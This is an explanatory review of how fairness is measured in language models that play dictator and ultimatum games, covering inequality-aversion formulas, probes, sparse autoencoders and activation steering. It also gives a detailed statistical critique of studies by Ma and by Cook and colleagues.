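# Probing and steering representations of fairness in language models that divide money

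## How fairness is measured in allocation games and looked for inside a model

Economists use small games about money to study how people treat one another. In the simplest, the dictator game, one player receives a sum, such as 100 dollars, and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. Researchers now have large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same games, and they find that the models give a lot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released for anyone to download, gives away 46.4% of its money on average when the prompt doesn't specify what sort of player it should be. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) likewise found that many models strongly prefer fair splits, though this preference shifts significantly with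 the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation.

When a model gives away half of 100 dollars, something inside it may track how unequal the two payoffs are and push the answer toward equality. Or the model may have learned only that "half" tends to follow a question about sharing 100 dollars. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in telling whether a model that chooses altruistically in one game has learned a general pattern for social decisions or is responding to cues peculiar to that game. Choices alone can't settle this, so five studies from 2025 and 2026 searched the models' internal numbers for a direction that goes with giving. They needed open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can read and alter. None of the models they studied has more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which puts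 them well below the strongest systems of 2026.

### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

The dictator game is a simplified version of the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers rarely make low offers. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt (1999) tabulated in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

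A proposer with no interest in the other player would make fairly similar offers, so those offers don't by themselves show a concern for fairness. To match the data, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of responders accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter of the money, 30% on at least a third and 10% on at least four ninths. With 100 dollars to divide, a purely selfish proposer facing these responders does best by offering a third, or about 33 dollars. Nine responders in ten accept, so the proposer keeps 60 dollars on average. Offering a quarter would bring an average of 45 dollars, and offering almost nothing about 30.

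Take away the responder's veto and that calculation disappears. A dictator who wants only money keeps all of it, and no one can answer back, which is why *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) treats the game as a pure measure of prosociality. People give anyway. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, which Zhang and colleagues use as their human benchmark, put the average gift at about 28%, and roughly two thirds of the dictators in it gave something. That figure has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one re-analysis, a comment that Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann published in 2014. They found the meta-study robust with one exception: Engel reported no significant effect when the rules also let the dictator take money from the other player, and they found one. (The exception is worth remembering, because some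 experiments on models include a "take" version.)

The human average of 28% combines people who behave quite differently. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 60% gave something less than half and 20% gave exactly half. In another, the proportions were roughly 40%, 20% and 40%. Dictators almost never gave more than half. Llama's average of 46.4% is close to an even split, which only a minority of people choose. Zhang and colleagues also calculated their average differently. They took the ten most likely next words or numbers in the model's answer, kept those that named a valid transfer and averaged them by probability. Their figure is therefore a mean over the answers one model might give to one prompt, whereas a human mean is taken over people.

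Even without strategic reasons to give, a dictator may have motives other than fairness. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which ran the game on reasoning models, notes that researchers attribute dictator gifts to altruism, a fairness norm or concern for one's self-image. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* favours the norm explanation. It treats equal splitting as a rule and says that breaking it causes psychological discomfort, which grows with the distance from an equal split and the person's propensity to follow rules. On this account, a dictator may give away 50 dollars without caring much about the recipient.

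### Putting a price on inequality

Fehr and Schmidt gave economics its standard formula for inequality aversion, a preference that lowers the value of an outcome as the payoffs become more unequal. For two players it reads:

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

At most one penalty applies at a time, because a player can't be both ahead and behind. The parameter α sets the penalty for each dollar a player is behind, and β sets the penalty for each dollar ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1, a player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α.

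Now give a dictator 100 dollars and compare two values of β:

| Gift | Kept | Lead over the other | U at β = 0.4 | U at β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 25 | 75 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

With β = 0.6, an equal split is worth 50 and keeping everything only 40, so the dictator gives half. With β = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 60, so the dictator gives nothing. The switch comes at β = 0.5 because giving away a dollar costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the gap by two. This trade-off is the same for every dollar until the payoffs are equal, so the dictator gives nothing when β is below 0.5 and half when it is above. Giving more than half would cost the dictator money and also leave them with less than the recipient, so the formula never yields a gift that large.

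The other parameter, α, accounts for rejections in the ultimatum game. A responder who accepts 20 dollars out of 100 ends up 60 dollars behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 20 − 60α, while rejecting is worth zero. A responder with an α above one third rejects the offer, leaving both players with nothing. In general, a responder rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α).

The model predicts that dictators give either half or nothing, but Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute this, since so many people give 10 or 30 dollars. They propose letting each further dollar of advantage weigh more than the last, which makes intermediate gifts optimal for some people. This change is reasonable, but it means that β can't be inferred from a gift of 30 dollars without assuming a particular curve for how the weight increases.

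Researchers have still applied the formula to language models. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game for pools of 2 to 10 units, with offers in whole units and 100 repetitions of each configuration. They estimated an α of about 0.454 and a β of about 0.542, and they give human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. The model's estimates suggest a stronger aversion to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of the human pattern.

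Both estimates are somewhat uncertain. Gemma accepted almost every positive offer, and by the formula a responder who takes 1 unit out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125, so the higher estimate presumably comes from the smaller pools, where a single unit is a large share. The β estimate is based on the average offer, which in an ultimatum game may partly reflect the risk of rejection. The human values of α and β are also less certain than the 28% benchmark, because Fehr and Schmidt chose their distribution to fit the pattern of ultimatum offers and rejections rather than measuring it person by person.

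### Three explanations of one gift

A fitted β summarises choices but doesn't show what produces them. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this about people. Their model doesn't explain why α and β are positive, and someone who only wanted to reward good intentions would behave as if they disliked being ahead. Causes are even harder to infer from a language model's choices, because a model trained to continue text could also answer 50 simply as a likely continuation.

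One candidate is a fairness motive, an internal state that responds to inequality between the payoffs and leads the model to make choices that reduce it, whoever is ahead. The term does not imply that the model has feelings. In a model with such a motive, some part of the computation would represent the gap between 100 and 0, and that representation would move the answer toward 50.

Generosity, by contrast, is a tendency to raise the other player's payoff, even past equality. A generous model gives because giving benefits the recipient, so if it stops at half, it does so for some reason other than generosity.

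An even split can also reflect response style, a tendency to produce certain words, numbers or a persona's manner whatever the payoffs are. The model may answer "50" because that number is associated with prompts of this kind. Or it may have adopted the persona of a kindly helper, who says "let's split it evenly" as routinely as "happy to help".

A model dividing 100 dollars with a stranger who has nothing would give the same amount under all three explanations. They can be distinguished only when the payoffs change, for instance when the other player starts out ahead. Zhang and colleagues follow common practice in economics and treat the amount given as the degree of altruism, because a purely self-interested player would give nothing. This is a sensible convention for measurement, but it can't show which of the three explanations is right, so researchers have turned to the model's internal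 computation to find out.

### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Ma (2025) describes the process for Llama-3.1-8B in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*. Each token becomes a list of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from what it receives and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each of 128,256 possible next tokens, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

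A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes its input. The residual stream is the running list of these numbers that each layer reads and adds to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the sum of the token's starting list and everything the layers up to that point have contributed. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, what enters at layer 10 is largely still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place both to read activations and to change them.

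A list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map, and the same geometry applies. A direction is an arrow in that space, also given by a list of numbers. To find how far a given state lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Researchers hope that some directions correspond to meaningful properties, so that a fair offer, say, scores high along one of them and an unfair offer scores low. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) puts it, that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. Successful interventions give the hypothesis some empirical support, but they don't guarantee that it holds for fairness.

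### Reading a direction

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract two averages. Researchers give the model many prompts of two kinds, record the residual stream at some layer for each prompt, average the recordings within each group, and take the difference. Ma illustrates this with a persona's age. Subtracting the average state over all trials with a 20-year-old dictator from the average over all trials with a 40-year-old one gives a vector for the change from 20 to 40. In his experiment, the persona's gender, the wording of the game and the prospect of meeting the recipient vary at random across the trials, so their effects should roughly cancel.

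The randomisation matters because the difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two groups. Ma argues that prompts entangle style, content and persona, and a vector computed from those prompts will mix them too. If every prompt in one group contains the word "generous" and every prompt in the other contains "selfish", the vector will reflect the difference between those words as well as any disposition to give.

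A trained probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers and uses it to predict, for example, whether the split in the prompt was fair. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions on labelled examples as good as possible, and the researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used in training.

A probe and a difference of averages can point in quite different directions even when both come from the same data. Suppose that fair and unfair prompts differ on average by 2 in one activation and by 1 in another, that the variance within each group is 4 for the first activation and 0.25 for the second, and that the two vary independently. The difference of averages is (2, 1). The best linear probe divides each entry by that activation's variance, which gives (0.5, 4). It relies almost entirely on the second activation, which differs less between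 the groups but separates them more reliably because it varies less within each group.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, provided that the researcher has ruled out trivial routes to a high score. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes the usual safeguard, a control task with random labels. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its high score is weak evidence that the activations encode the property. Even a probe that passes this test doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that a property can be easy to decode from the activations while playing no active part in the output. This is a particular risk with money games because the prompt states the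 amounts, so it would be surprising if a probe could not find some trace of who gets more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recalls that work between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information that probes could find in models, and it urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of that information.

Probes and differences of averages both need the researcher to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features first, and the researcher works out what they represent afterwards. It is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction with a strength attached, and the autoencoder is called sparse because nearly all features are at zero for any given text. Zhang and colleagues selected 2,048 features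 for study and state that these make up 0.024% of the total across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This implies roughly 8.5 million features, or more than a quarter of a million per layer, to describe lists of 4,096 numbers.

SAEs are appealing because many of their features match something a person can recognise. Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it or the tokens it makes more likely. Zhang and colleagues used the tokens, and sorted features that promote "split" and "equal" under fairness and features that promote "zero" and "minimal" under self-interest. Such labels are useful, but they describe vocabulary. A feature that makes the word "equal" more likely could equally belong to a fairness motive or a style of answering. SAEs also have known defects. Barez and colleagues discuss duplicated features, features that split or absorb one another,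 and sets of features that differ between training runs with different random starts.

### Changing a direction

To learn whether a direction matters for the output, one has to interfere with it. Steering does this by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model is generating its answer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and h' is the altered state that the next layer receives. The steering coefficient α sets the strength and sign of the change, and is unrelated to the α in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. If v points from selfish toward generous prompts, a positive α should raise the gift, a negative α should lower it, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The vector can come from any of the tools above, as a difference of averages, a probe's weights or a weighted sum of SAE features.

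Choosing the steering coefficient is a practical problem. Ma cites earlier work in which coefficients above 15 could make a model produce nonsense, although he tried values up to 30 himself. A coefficient is hard to interpret on its own because the effect also depends on the length of v and the size of the activations it is added to. Sadeghi and Becker therefore apply each vector to neutral sentences unrelated to the concept, measure how far the model's next-word predictions shift, and compare vectors only at equal shifts. Otherwise a vector could look effective merely because it disrupts the model more.

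Activation patching replaces activations, whereas steering adds to them. Zhang and colleagues ran the dictator game with a prompt that told the model to be selfish. Without changing that prompt, they replaced the values of selected features with those recorded at the same layer and position under a prompt that told the model to be generous. If the gift rises, the swapped activations are enough to raise it. An advantage of patching is that the model computed the new values itself, though in another context, while steering may produce a state that no ordinary text would.

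*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes "amnesic probing", in which researchers erase the information about a property from the activations and check whether the model's predictions change. If they don't, the model probably wasn't relying on that information, even if a probe could read it accurately.

An intervention thus supports a stronger conclusion than a probe does, namely that changing this part of the state changes the output. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that reads a property best is also the best one to steer along, using three models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built a series of directions running from that of a classifier like the one in the example above to the plain difference of averages. For truthfulness and for sentiment, the best probe was never the best steering vector at the layer they had chosen in advance, and directions nearer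 to the difference of averages steered better. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The result may not carry over exactly to fairness, which was not one of the two concepts. Still, it is a good reason not to treat failed steering along a probe's direction as proof that the model does not use the property.

Successful steering also needs careful interpretation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that interventions raise questions of effectiveness, faithfulness and selectivity. These are roughly whether the intervention works, whether it works through the route the model ordinarily takes, and whether it changes only what it was meant to change. Selectivity is a particular problem in money games because a vector built from "generous" and "selfish" prompts may combine a response to unequal payoffs, a readiness to give, the vocabulary of kindness and the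 habits of a kindly character. If adding the vector raises a gift from 20 dollars to 50, it has affected the answer, but the increase alone doesn't show which of those components caused it.

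## Ma: a direction from giving nothing to giving half

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, compared a model's activations in games where it gave half of the money with its activations in games where it gave nothing, and used the difference as a decision vector. The article is the journal version of a preprint that he first drafted in January 2025. Ma wrote it for sociologists who use language models as stand-ins for people, so he concentrates on how a persona's gender, its age and the wording of the game affect the choice. He uses the decision vector to measure those influences, but it is also a natural candidate for a fairness direction.

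### The games

Ma had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play 1,000 dictator games in which it could transfer up to 20 dollars to a recipient. Ma counts a transfer of 10 dollars as the fair split because it left both players with 30 (so the dictator must have started with 40 and the recipient with 20). Ma randomly varied the persona's gender, its age from 20 to 60, whether the dictator would meet the recipient afterwards, and the framing of each game. The dictator could only give money in the "give" framing, but could also take up to 20 dollars from the recipient in the "take" framing.

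After each game, Ma asked the model how much each player ended up with. The model answered correctly in 571 of the 1,000 games, and he based his behavioural analysis on those. It gave 10 dollars, half the stake, in 371 of them and nothing in the other 200. It never took money, even when the rules allowed it. The average gift was 6.50 dollars, or about 32% of the stake, well below the 46.4% that Zhang and colleagues measured in the same model with a different prompt. That average is close to the human figure of 28%, but many people give amounts between nothing and half. Llama never did, which is what the simplest version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts.

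The failed checks matter for any claim about fairness, because the model presumably has to work out the payoffs before its internal state can respond to unequal ones. After 43% of the games, it couldn't state the payoffs correctly.

Ma fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each variable changes the odds of giving anything. The give framing had a coefficient of 1.059, which multiplies the odds by 2.88. Ma describes this as being 2.88 times more likely to give, but the figure applies to odds, not probabilities. His appendix lists 334 valid games with the give framing and 237 with the take framing. Together with the coefficient, these counts imply that the model gave half in roughly 75% of the first group and 51% of the second. The prospect of meeting the recipient had a coefficient of 0.815, also clearly different from zero. Age had no detectable effect. A female persona had a coefficient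 of 0.211, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.153 to 0.575, so Ma couldn't tell whether gender mattered.

### From activations to a push on the decision

Ma computed the decision vector at each layer by taking the average residual stream over games in which the model gave 10 dollars and subtracting the average over games in which it gave nothing. He built a vector for each prompt variable in the same way. The gender vector, for example, is the average for female minus the average for male.

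The vectors for different variables may overlap. If the model associates "female" with "younger", part of the gender vector will really be about age. Ma therefore orthogonalised them, which means subtracting from each vector whatever part lies along the others. For gender and age the formula is:

purified gender = gender − (gender · age / |age|²) × age

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |age| is the length of the age vector. The purified vector is perpendicular to the age vector. Ma extended the procedure to all four variables.

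He then projected each purified vector onto the decision vector, keeping only the part that points along it. He used the size of that part to measure how strongly the variable pushes the model from giving nothing toward giving half. He multiplied this projection by a steering coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model played. Ma wanted to change only the amount the model gave, and injecting the whole gender vector might also have changed its style or the reasons it offered.

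Before injecting any vectors, Ma measured the cosine similarity between each variable's vector and the decision vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The framing vector's cosine was close to 1, so the direction from "take" to "give" was almost the same as the direction from giving nothing to giving half. Ma takes this as evidence that framing is pivotal in guiding the model's decisions. The cosine for gender was between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the layer. For meeting the recipient, it started low and rose in later layers. For age, it was high in the first two layers and then fell sharply.

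### The framing inside the decision vector

That near-perfect alignment may simply reflect differences between the prompts. Ma could randomise the prompt variables but not the decision, which the model made partly in response to the prompt. Games in which it gave half therefore differ in their wording from games in which it gave nothing.

The size of the difference follows from the estimates above. About 250 of the 371 games that ended in an even split had the give framing, or 67%. Among the 200 games that ended with no gift, the figure is about 84, or 42%. Subtracting one average from the other thus leaves about a quarter of the framing vector inside the decision vector:

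decision vector ≈ 0.25 × framing vector + everything else that differs between the two groups

If the recorded activations contained no trace of the decision, the last term would shrink to small contributions from the other prompt variables, and the decision vector would point almost exactly along the framing vector. Ma would then have found a cosine close to 1 even though the model had not represented its choice.

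Ma's interpretation could still be right, since a model might represent the framing and the decision along one shared direction. But the other variables make this less convincing. The prospect of meeting the recipient changed the model's behaviour nearly as much as the framing did, yet its vector aligned only weakly with the decision vector in the early layers. Gender's vector aligned moderately, although gender had no statistically clear effect on behaviour. These results would be odd if alignment measured influence on the choice. They make more sense if the framing changes the activations a great deal because it changes the instructions, and so dominates any vector that includes some of that change.

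Ma never corrected the decision vector for this. He orthogonalised the prompt variables against one another, but used the decision vector as a raw difference in each later step. A fairly easy correction would have been to compare givers with non-givers separately within the give games and within the take games, and then average the two differences. By the estimates above, each of the four groups would have had more than 80 games.

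Even a corrected vector would not show what the direction represents. Llama gave only 0 or 10 dollars, and going from 0 to 10 makes the payoffs equal, raises the recipient's payoff and changes the number in the answer at the same time.

### What the injections added

The confound also affects the steering experiment, because Ma's procedure removes the framing from the gender vector and then largely puts it back. For example, suppose the framing vector is (10, 0), the decision vector is (5, 0.5), and the gender vector is (1, 1). The framing and decision vectors have a cosine of 0.995.

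Removing the framing from the gender vector leaves (0, 1). Projecting that onto the decision vector gives about (0.10, 0.01). This injected vector has a length of 0.10, compared with 1.41 for the original, and points almost entirely in the framing direction, which the previous step was meant to remove.

When the framing and decision vectors are nearly parallel, any vector orthogonal to the framing vector is also nearly orthogonal to the decision vector, so its projection onto the decision vector is small. The injected vectors for gender, age, framing and meeting are all multiples of the decision vector, because each has been projected onto it. Ma writes that the injected vectors are orthogonal to one another, but that is true only of the purified vectors before projection.

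Ma's charts suggest that purifying the vectors left very little overlap between gender and the decision. The product of the purified gender vector and the decision vector was at most about 0.01 in size, compared with up to about 10 for framing. Even at his largest steering coefficient, 30, injecting the gender vector would have moved the activations along the decision vector only about 3% as far as switching from the take framing to the give framing does. Purification may also explain what Ma calls a "dissociation" between alignment and magnitude, in which gender aligns moderately with the decision but has a minuscule effect on it. He measured the alignment using the original gender vector and the effect using the purified one, so the alignment may have come mostly from framing.

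Another difficulty is that Ma measured the effect with the gender coefficient, which is the gap between female and male personas. As he describes the procedure, he added the same vector in every game of a run, whatever the persona's gender. This should make all personas more generous or all of them less so, and there is no obvious reason it would widen the gap. The share of games in which the model gave half would have been a more direct outcome, but Ma does not report how it changed with the injections.

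### The 1,891 runs

Ma injected the gender projection at each of 31 layers with each of 61 steering coefficients, from −30 to 30. For each of the 1,891 combinations, he ran 1,000 new games and refitted the regression. The gender coefficient was statistically significant in 320 combinations (17%). It was positive in 315 of these and negative in 5.

The significant results were almost all positive, whether the steering coefficient was positive or negative. If the injections had worked as intended, positive steering coefficients would have raised the gender coefficient and negative ones would have lowered it. The correlation between the two coefficients was below 0.05 in absolute value. Given the noise in each run, this means that moving the steering coefficient from −30 to 30 changed the gender coefficient by no more than about 0.03 on average, while the standard error of a single estimate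 is about 0.18.

Many of the 320 significant results could have occurred without any injection. The estimated effect of gender in the unsteered model was 0.211, and if the true effect is anywhere near that, rerunning the experiment without injection would often give a significant positive result. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce only about 95 significant results, half of them negative, but that figure assumes gender has no effect in the unsteered model.

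The following power calculation is this reference's own, not Ma's. It estimates how often a rerun would give a statistically significant result. The confidence interval from −0.153 to 0.575 is 0.728 wide, which implies a standard error of 0.728 / 3.92, or 0.186. A rerun is significantly positive when its estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.364. If the true coefficient is 0.211, the estimate has to be at least 0.153 above it, or 0.82 standard errors. This happens in about 20.5% of reruns. A significantly negative result would occur in about one rerun in a thousand.

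The unsteered estimate is itself noisy, so the true coefficient could be well above or below 0.211. The table gives the expected results of 1,891 reruns with no injection at several possible values:

| True gender coefficient | Significantly positive | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|
| −0.153 (lower end of the interval) | 5 | 242 |
| 0 | 47 | 47 |
| 0.18 | 304 | 3 |
| 0.211 (the unsteered estimate) | 388 | 2 |
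| 0.575 (upper end of the interval) | 1,649 | 0 |
| *Ma's steered runs* | *315* | *5* |

The range is very wide, so we can't tell from the unsteered estimate alone how many significant results to expect. But if the true coefficient were about 0.18, which is well inside the interval, we would expect counts close to Ma's even if injection had no effect. That would explain the total, why few results are negative, and why the counts don't depend on the sign of the steering coefficient. An injection that raised the gender coefficient by the same amount at every layer and strength, in both directions, would also fit, but it's hard to see how adding a vector and subtracting it could have the same effect.

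The number of valid answers is consistent with this. Ma reports an average of 615 per run, with a standard deviation of 15.33. If every game in every run had the same 61.5% probability of passing the check, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 15.4. That leaves almost no variation for the layer or strength of the injection to explain.

The steered runs did produce more valid answers on average than the original 571. Ma suggests that the injection pushes the model toward a clearer decision and so helps it follow the format, but that effect should presumably grow with the steering coefficient. The original 1,000 games may instead have been an unlucky sample, though a result 2.9 standard deviations below the later average would be rather unusual, or some other detail of the set-up may have differed between the two stages. Ma could have checked this using the 31 of his 1,891 runs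 with a steering coefficient of zero, which injects nothing. These should be plain repetitions of the original experiment, but he doesn't analyse them separately.

### Side effects on the other variables

Ma also tested whether the gender injections changed the coefficients of the other variables. The coefficients for age and framing rarely changed, but the one for meeting the recipient changed more often. He suggests that the model may have captured a pattern found in research on people, in which women's generosity varies more with social distance than men's.

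The charts in the appendix to Ma's preprint suggest a simpler explanation. They show the unsteered coefficient minus the steered one, and for meeting the recipient the differences run from about −0.007 to 1.067, so the original coefficient of 0.815 was higher than the estimate in practically every steered run. A comparison that starts from such a high value will often show a drop, whatever the injection does. The drop could also help explain why the regression accounted for less of the variation in the steered runs, since a variable with a smaller effect predicts less. Ma attributes that reduction to the injection adding an influence that the regression doesn't include.

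Ma counts 284 of the 320 significant gender results, or 89%, as clean because no other variable changed significantly in those runs. He takes this as evidence that one can steer on gender without disturbing other influences. But the appendix chart marks a change in the meeting coefficient in about 13% of all 1,891 runs, so about 87% of a random selection of runs would look clean too. The 89% figure doesn't show precise control if the injections changed very little.

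### Ma's reading and its limit

Ma expected a stronger correlation with the steering coefficient, and he attributes its absence to complex interactions inside the model that his framework doesn't fully capture. He still concludes that a substantial share of the injections influenced the model's decisions in line with his theory. He adds that because the significant coefficients range continuously from 0.32 to 0.66, researchers can pick an injection that produces the effect size they want.

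That advice is risky. With about 600 valid games, a coefficient must reach about 0.33 to 0.35 to be significant, which is roughly the bottom of his range. The top is the largest of 1,891 noisy estimates, and such an estimate usually shrinks when the run is repeated. A researcher who chose the combination that gave 0.66 should expect a coefficient much closer to 0.2 the next time, unless fresh games with the same injection showed otherwise.

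Ma claims only internal validity, meaning that a concept corresponds to a direction that affects the model's computation. He leaves external validity, meaning that the model behaves like people, to studies that compare models with human subjects. This restriction is sensible, but the problems with the decision vector and the injections concern internal validity. The experiment provides no good evidence that Ma found a direction for fair division in Llama. It also doesn't show that Llama lacks one, because the injections were too weak to test for it and the vector mixed the decision with framing.

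Ma recommends that other researchers decide in advance what counts as success, including which way they expect the outcome to change. His gender injections don't meet that standard, since 315 of the 320 significant coefficients were positive whichever way he steered the model.

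## Cook and colleagues: control vectors and estimated aversion to inequality

Ma sorted his games by outcome, so his decision vector picked up the wording that had influenced the outcome. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Board, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues avoided this by keeping the text of a game fixed and changing only a few words about what kind of player the model should be. They also fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the choices of nine models and compared steering with two ways of changing the prompt.

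### The games and the offers

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models. Eight have between 7 and 27 billion parameters: three from Mistral, Microsoft's Phi 4 and its two reasoning versions, Google's Gemma 3, and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. The other two, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, have about 109 and 400 billion, though only part of each is active at a time. Both exceed the 70-billion limit that otherwise holds for these five studies. Cook and colleagues used them in only a few exercises, and the four models whose steered choices they discuss are all among the smaller eight.

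In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, the split goes ahead. If B rejects it, A keeps everything, so A loses nothing from a rejection. As a check, they ran a "pie game", in which B chooses which of the two shares to take, so even a selfish A should divide the pot in half. The eight smaller models offered between about 46% and 60% in that game. An even split is both fair and in A's interest there, but a model that always answered "half" would also pass the check.

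Each model played 120 dictator games with three kinds of prompt. In one, the model divided the pot with the user. In another, it was Player A and gave to Player B. In the third, it advised Player A, and the prompt added that A's objective was to get as many points as possible. Cook and colleagues plot the distribution of offers, which for several models has peaks near zero and near half, but they don't count the equal splits. Their regressions imply these average offers, as a percentage of the pot, when the model doesn't have to explain its choice:

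| Model | Gives to the user | Gives to Player B | Advises Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 49 | 49 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16 | 44 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29 | 51 | 6 |
| OLMo 2 | 51 | 54 | 53 |
| Phi 4 | 54 | 45 | 52 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36 | 44 | 30 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34 | 47 | 35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46 | 45 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

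The payoffs are the same in all three columns, so a model that responded only to payoffs would make the same offer in each. Cook and colleagues attribute the differences to the role the model plays. But only the advice prompt says that the player wants as many points as possible, which could explain why Scout and the Mistral Small models advise giving almost nothing. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommend giving about half despite that goal. This is bad advice, and it looks more like a fixed association between sharing and "half" than a response to the instructions, although a strong enough fairness motive could also produce it.

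Cook and colleagues suspect that training models to please users makes them generous. If so, they should give the most when the recipient is the user. Phi 4 and Maverick fit this prediction, but both Mistral Small models and both reasoning versions of Phi 4 gave more to Player B than to the user.

Some models may also have confused the game with the ultimatum game. When asked to explain its offer of 40%, Phi 4 answered that people commonly accept offers of around 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 wrote that it was betting the user would accept something rather than nothing. Neither reason makes sense when a rejection leaves the proposer with the whole pot. Written reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but given the accept-or-reject wording, we can't completely rule out that fear of rejection influenced these offers.

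### Estimating aversion to being ahead

Cook and colleagues assumed that a model values each offer by the Fehr–Schmidt formula plus random noise, and picks the offer with the highest total. This makes the probability of an offer proportional to exp(v/λ), where v is the formula's value for that offer and λ sets the amount of noise. They considered offers in steps of a tenth of the pot and searched for the parameters that made the observed choices most likely.

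They use α for being ahead and β for being behind, the reverse of the usual notation, and they report natural logarithms. Converted back, with β again as the penalty for being ahead, the estimates are:

| Model | β (ahead) | α (behind) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
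| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |

Gemma 3 is missing because it always offered zero, which left no variation to fit.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found that people have an average β (aversion to being ahead) of 0.331 and an average α (aversion to being behind) of 0.467. Cook and colleagues cite it, but the human values they print convert to 0.42 for being ahead and 0.49 for being behind. An earlier version of the meta-analysis from the same year gives 0.290 for being ahead and 0.426 for being behind, so Cook and colleagues may have printed the figure for being behind under the wrong letter. Whichever of these figures is used, every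 model except Maverick is far above the human average for being ahead.

Eight of the nine models have an estimated β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. Taken literally, Phi 4's β of 1.48 means that keeping 100 dollars while the other player has nothing is worth 100 − 148, or −48, so the model would rather discard the money than keep it. Cook and colleagues never gave the models the option to discard money.

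These high values don't tell us much, because a game with a fixed pot can't separate the three parameters. With the price of giving fixed, each further dollar given below an equal split raises the formula's value by 2β − 1, and each further dollar above it lowers the value by 1 + 2α. The probabilities depend only on these slopes divided by λ:

(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

Two numbers can't determine three unknowns. For Phi 4, all of the following combinations predict exactly the same choices, with a probability of about 42% for an equal split and 22% for an offer of 40%:

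| β | α | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1.48 (published) | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| 2.39 | 3.95 | 0.60 |

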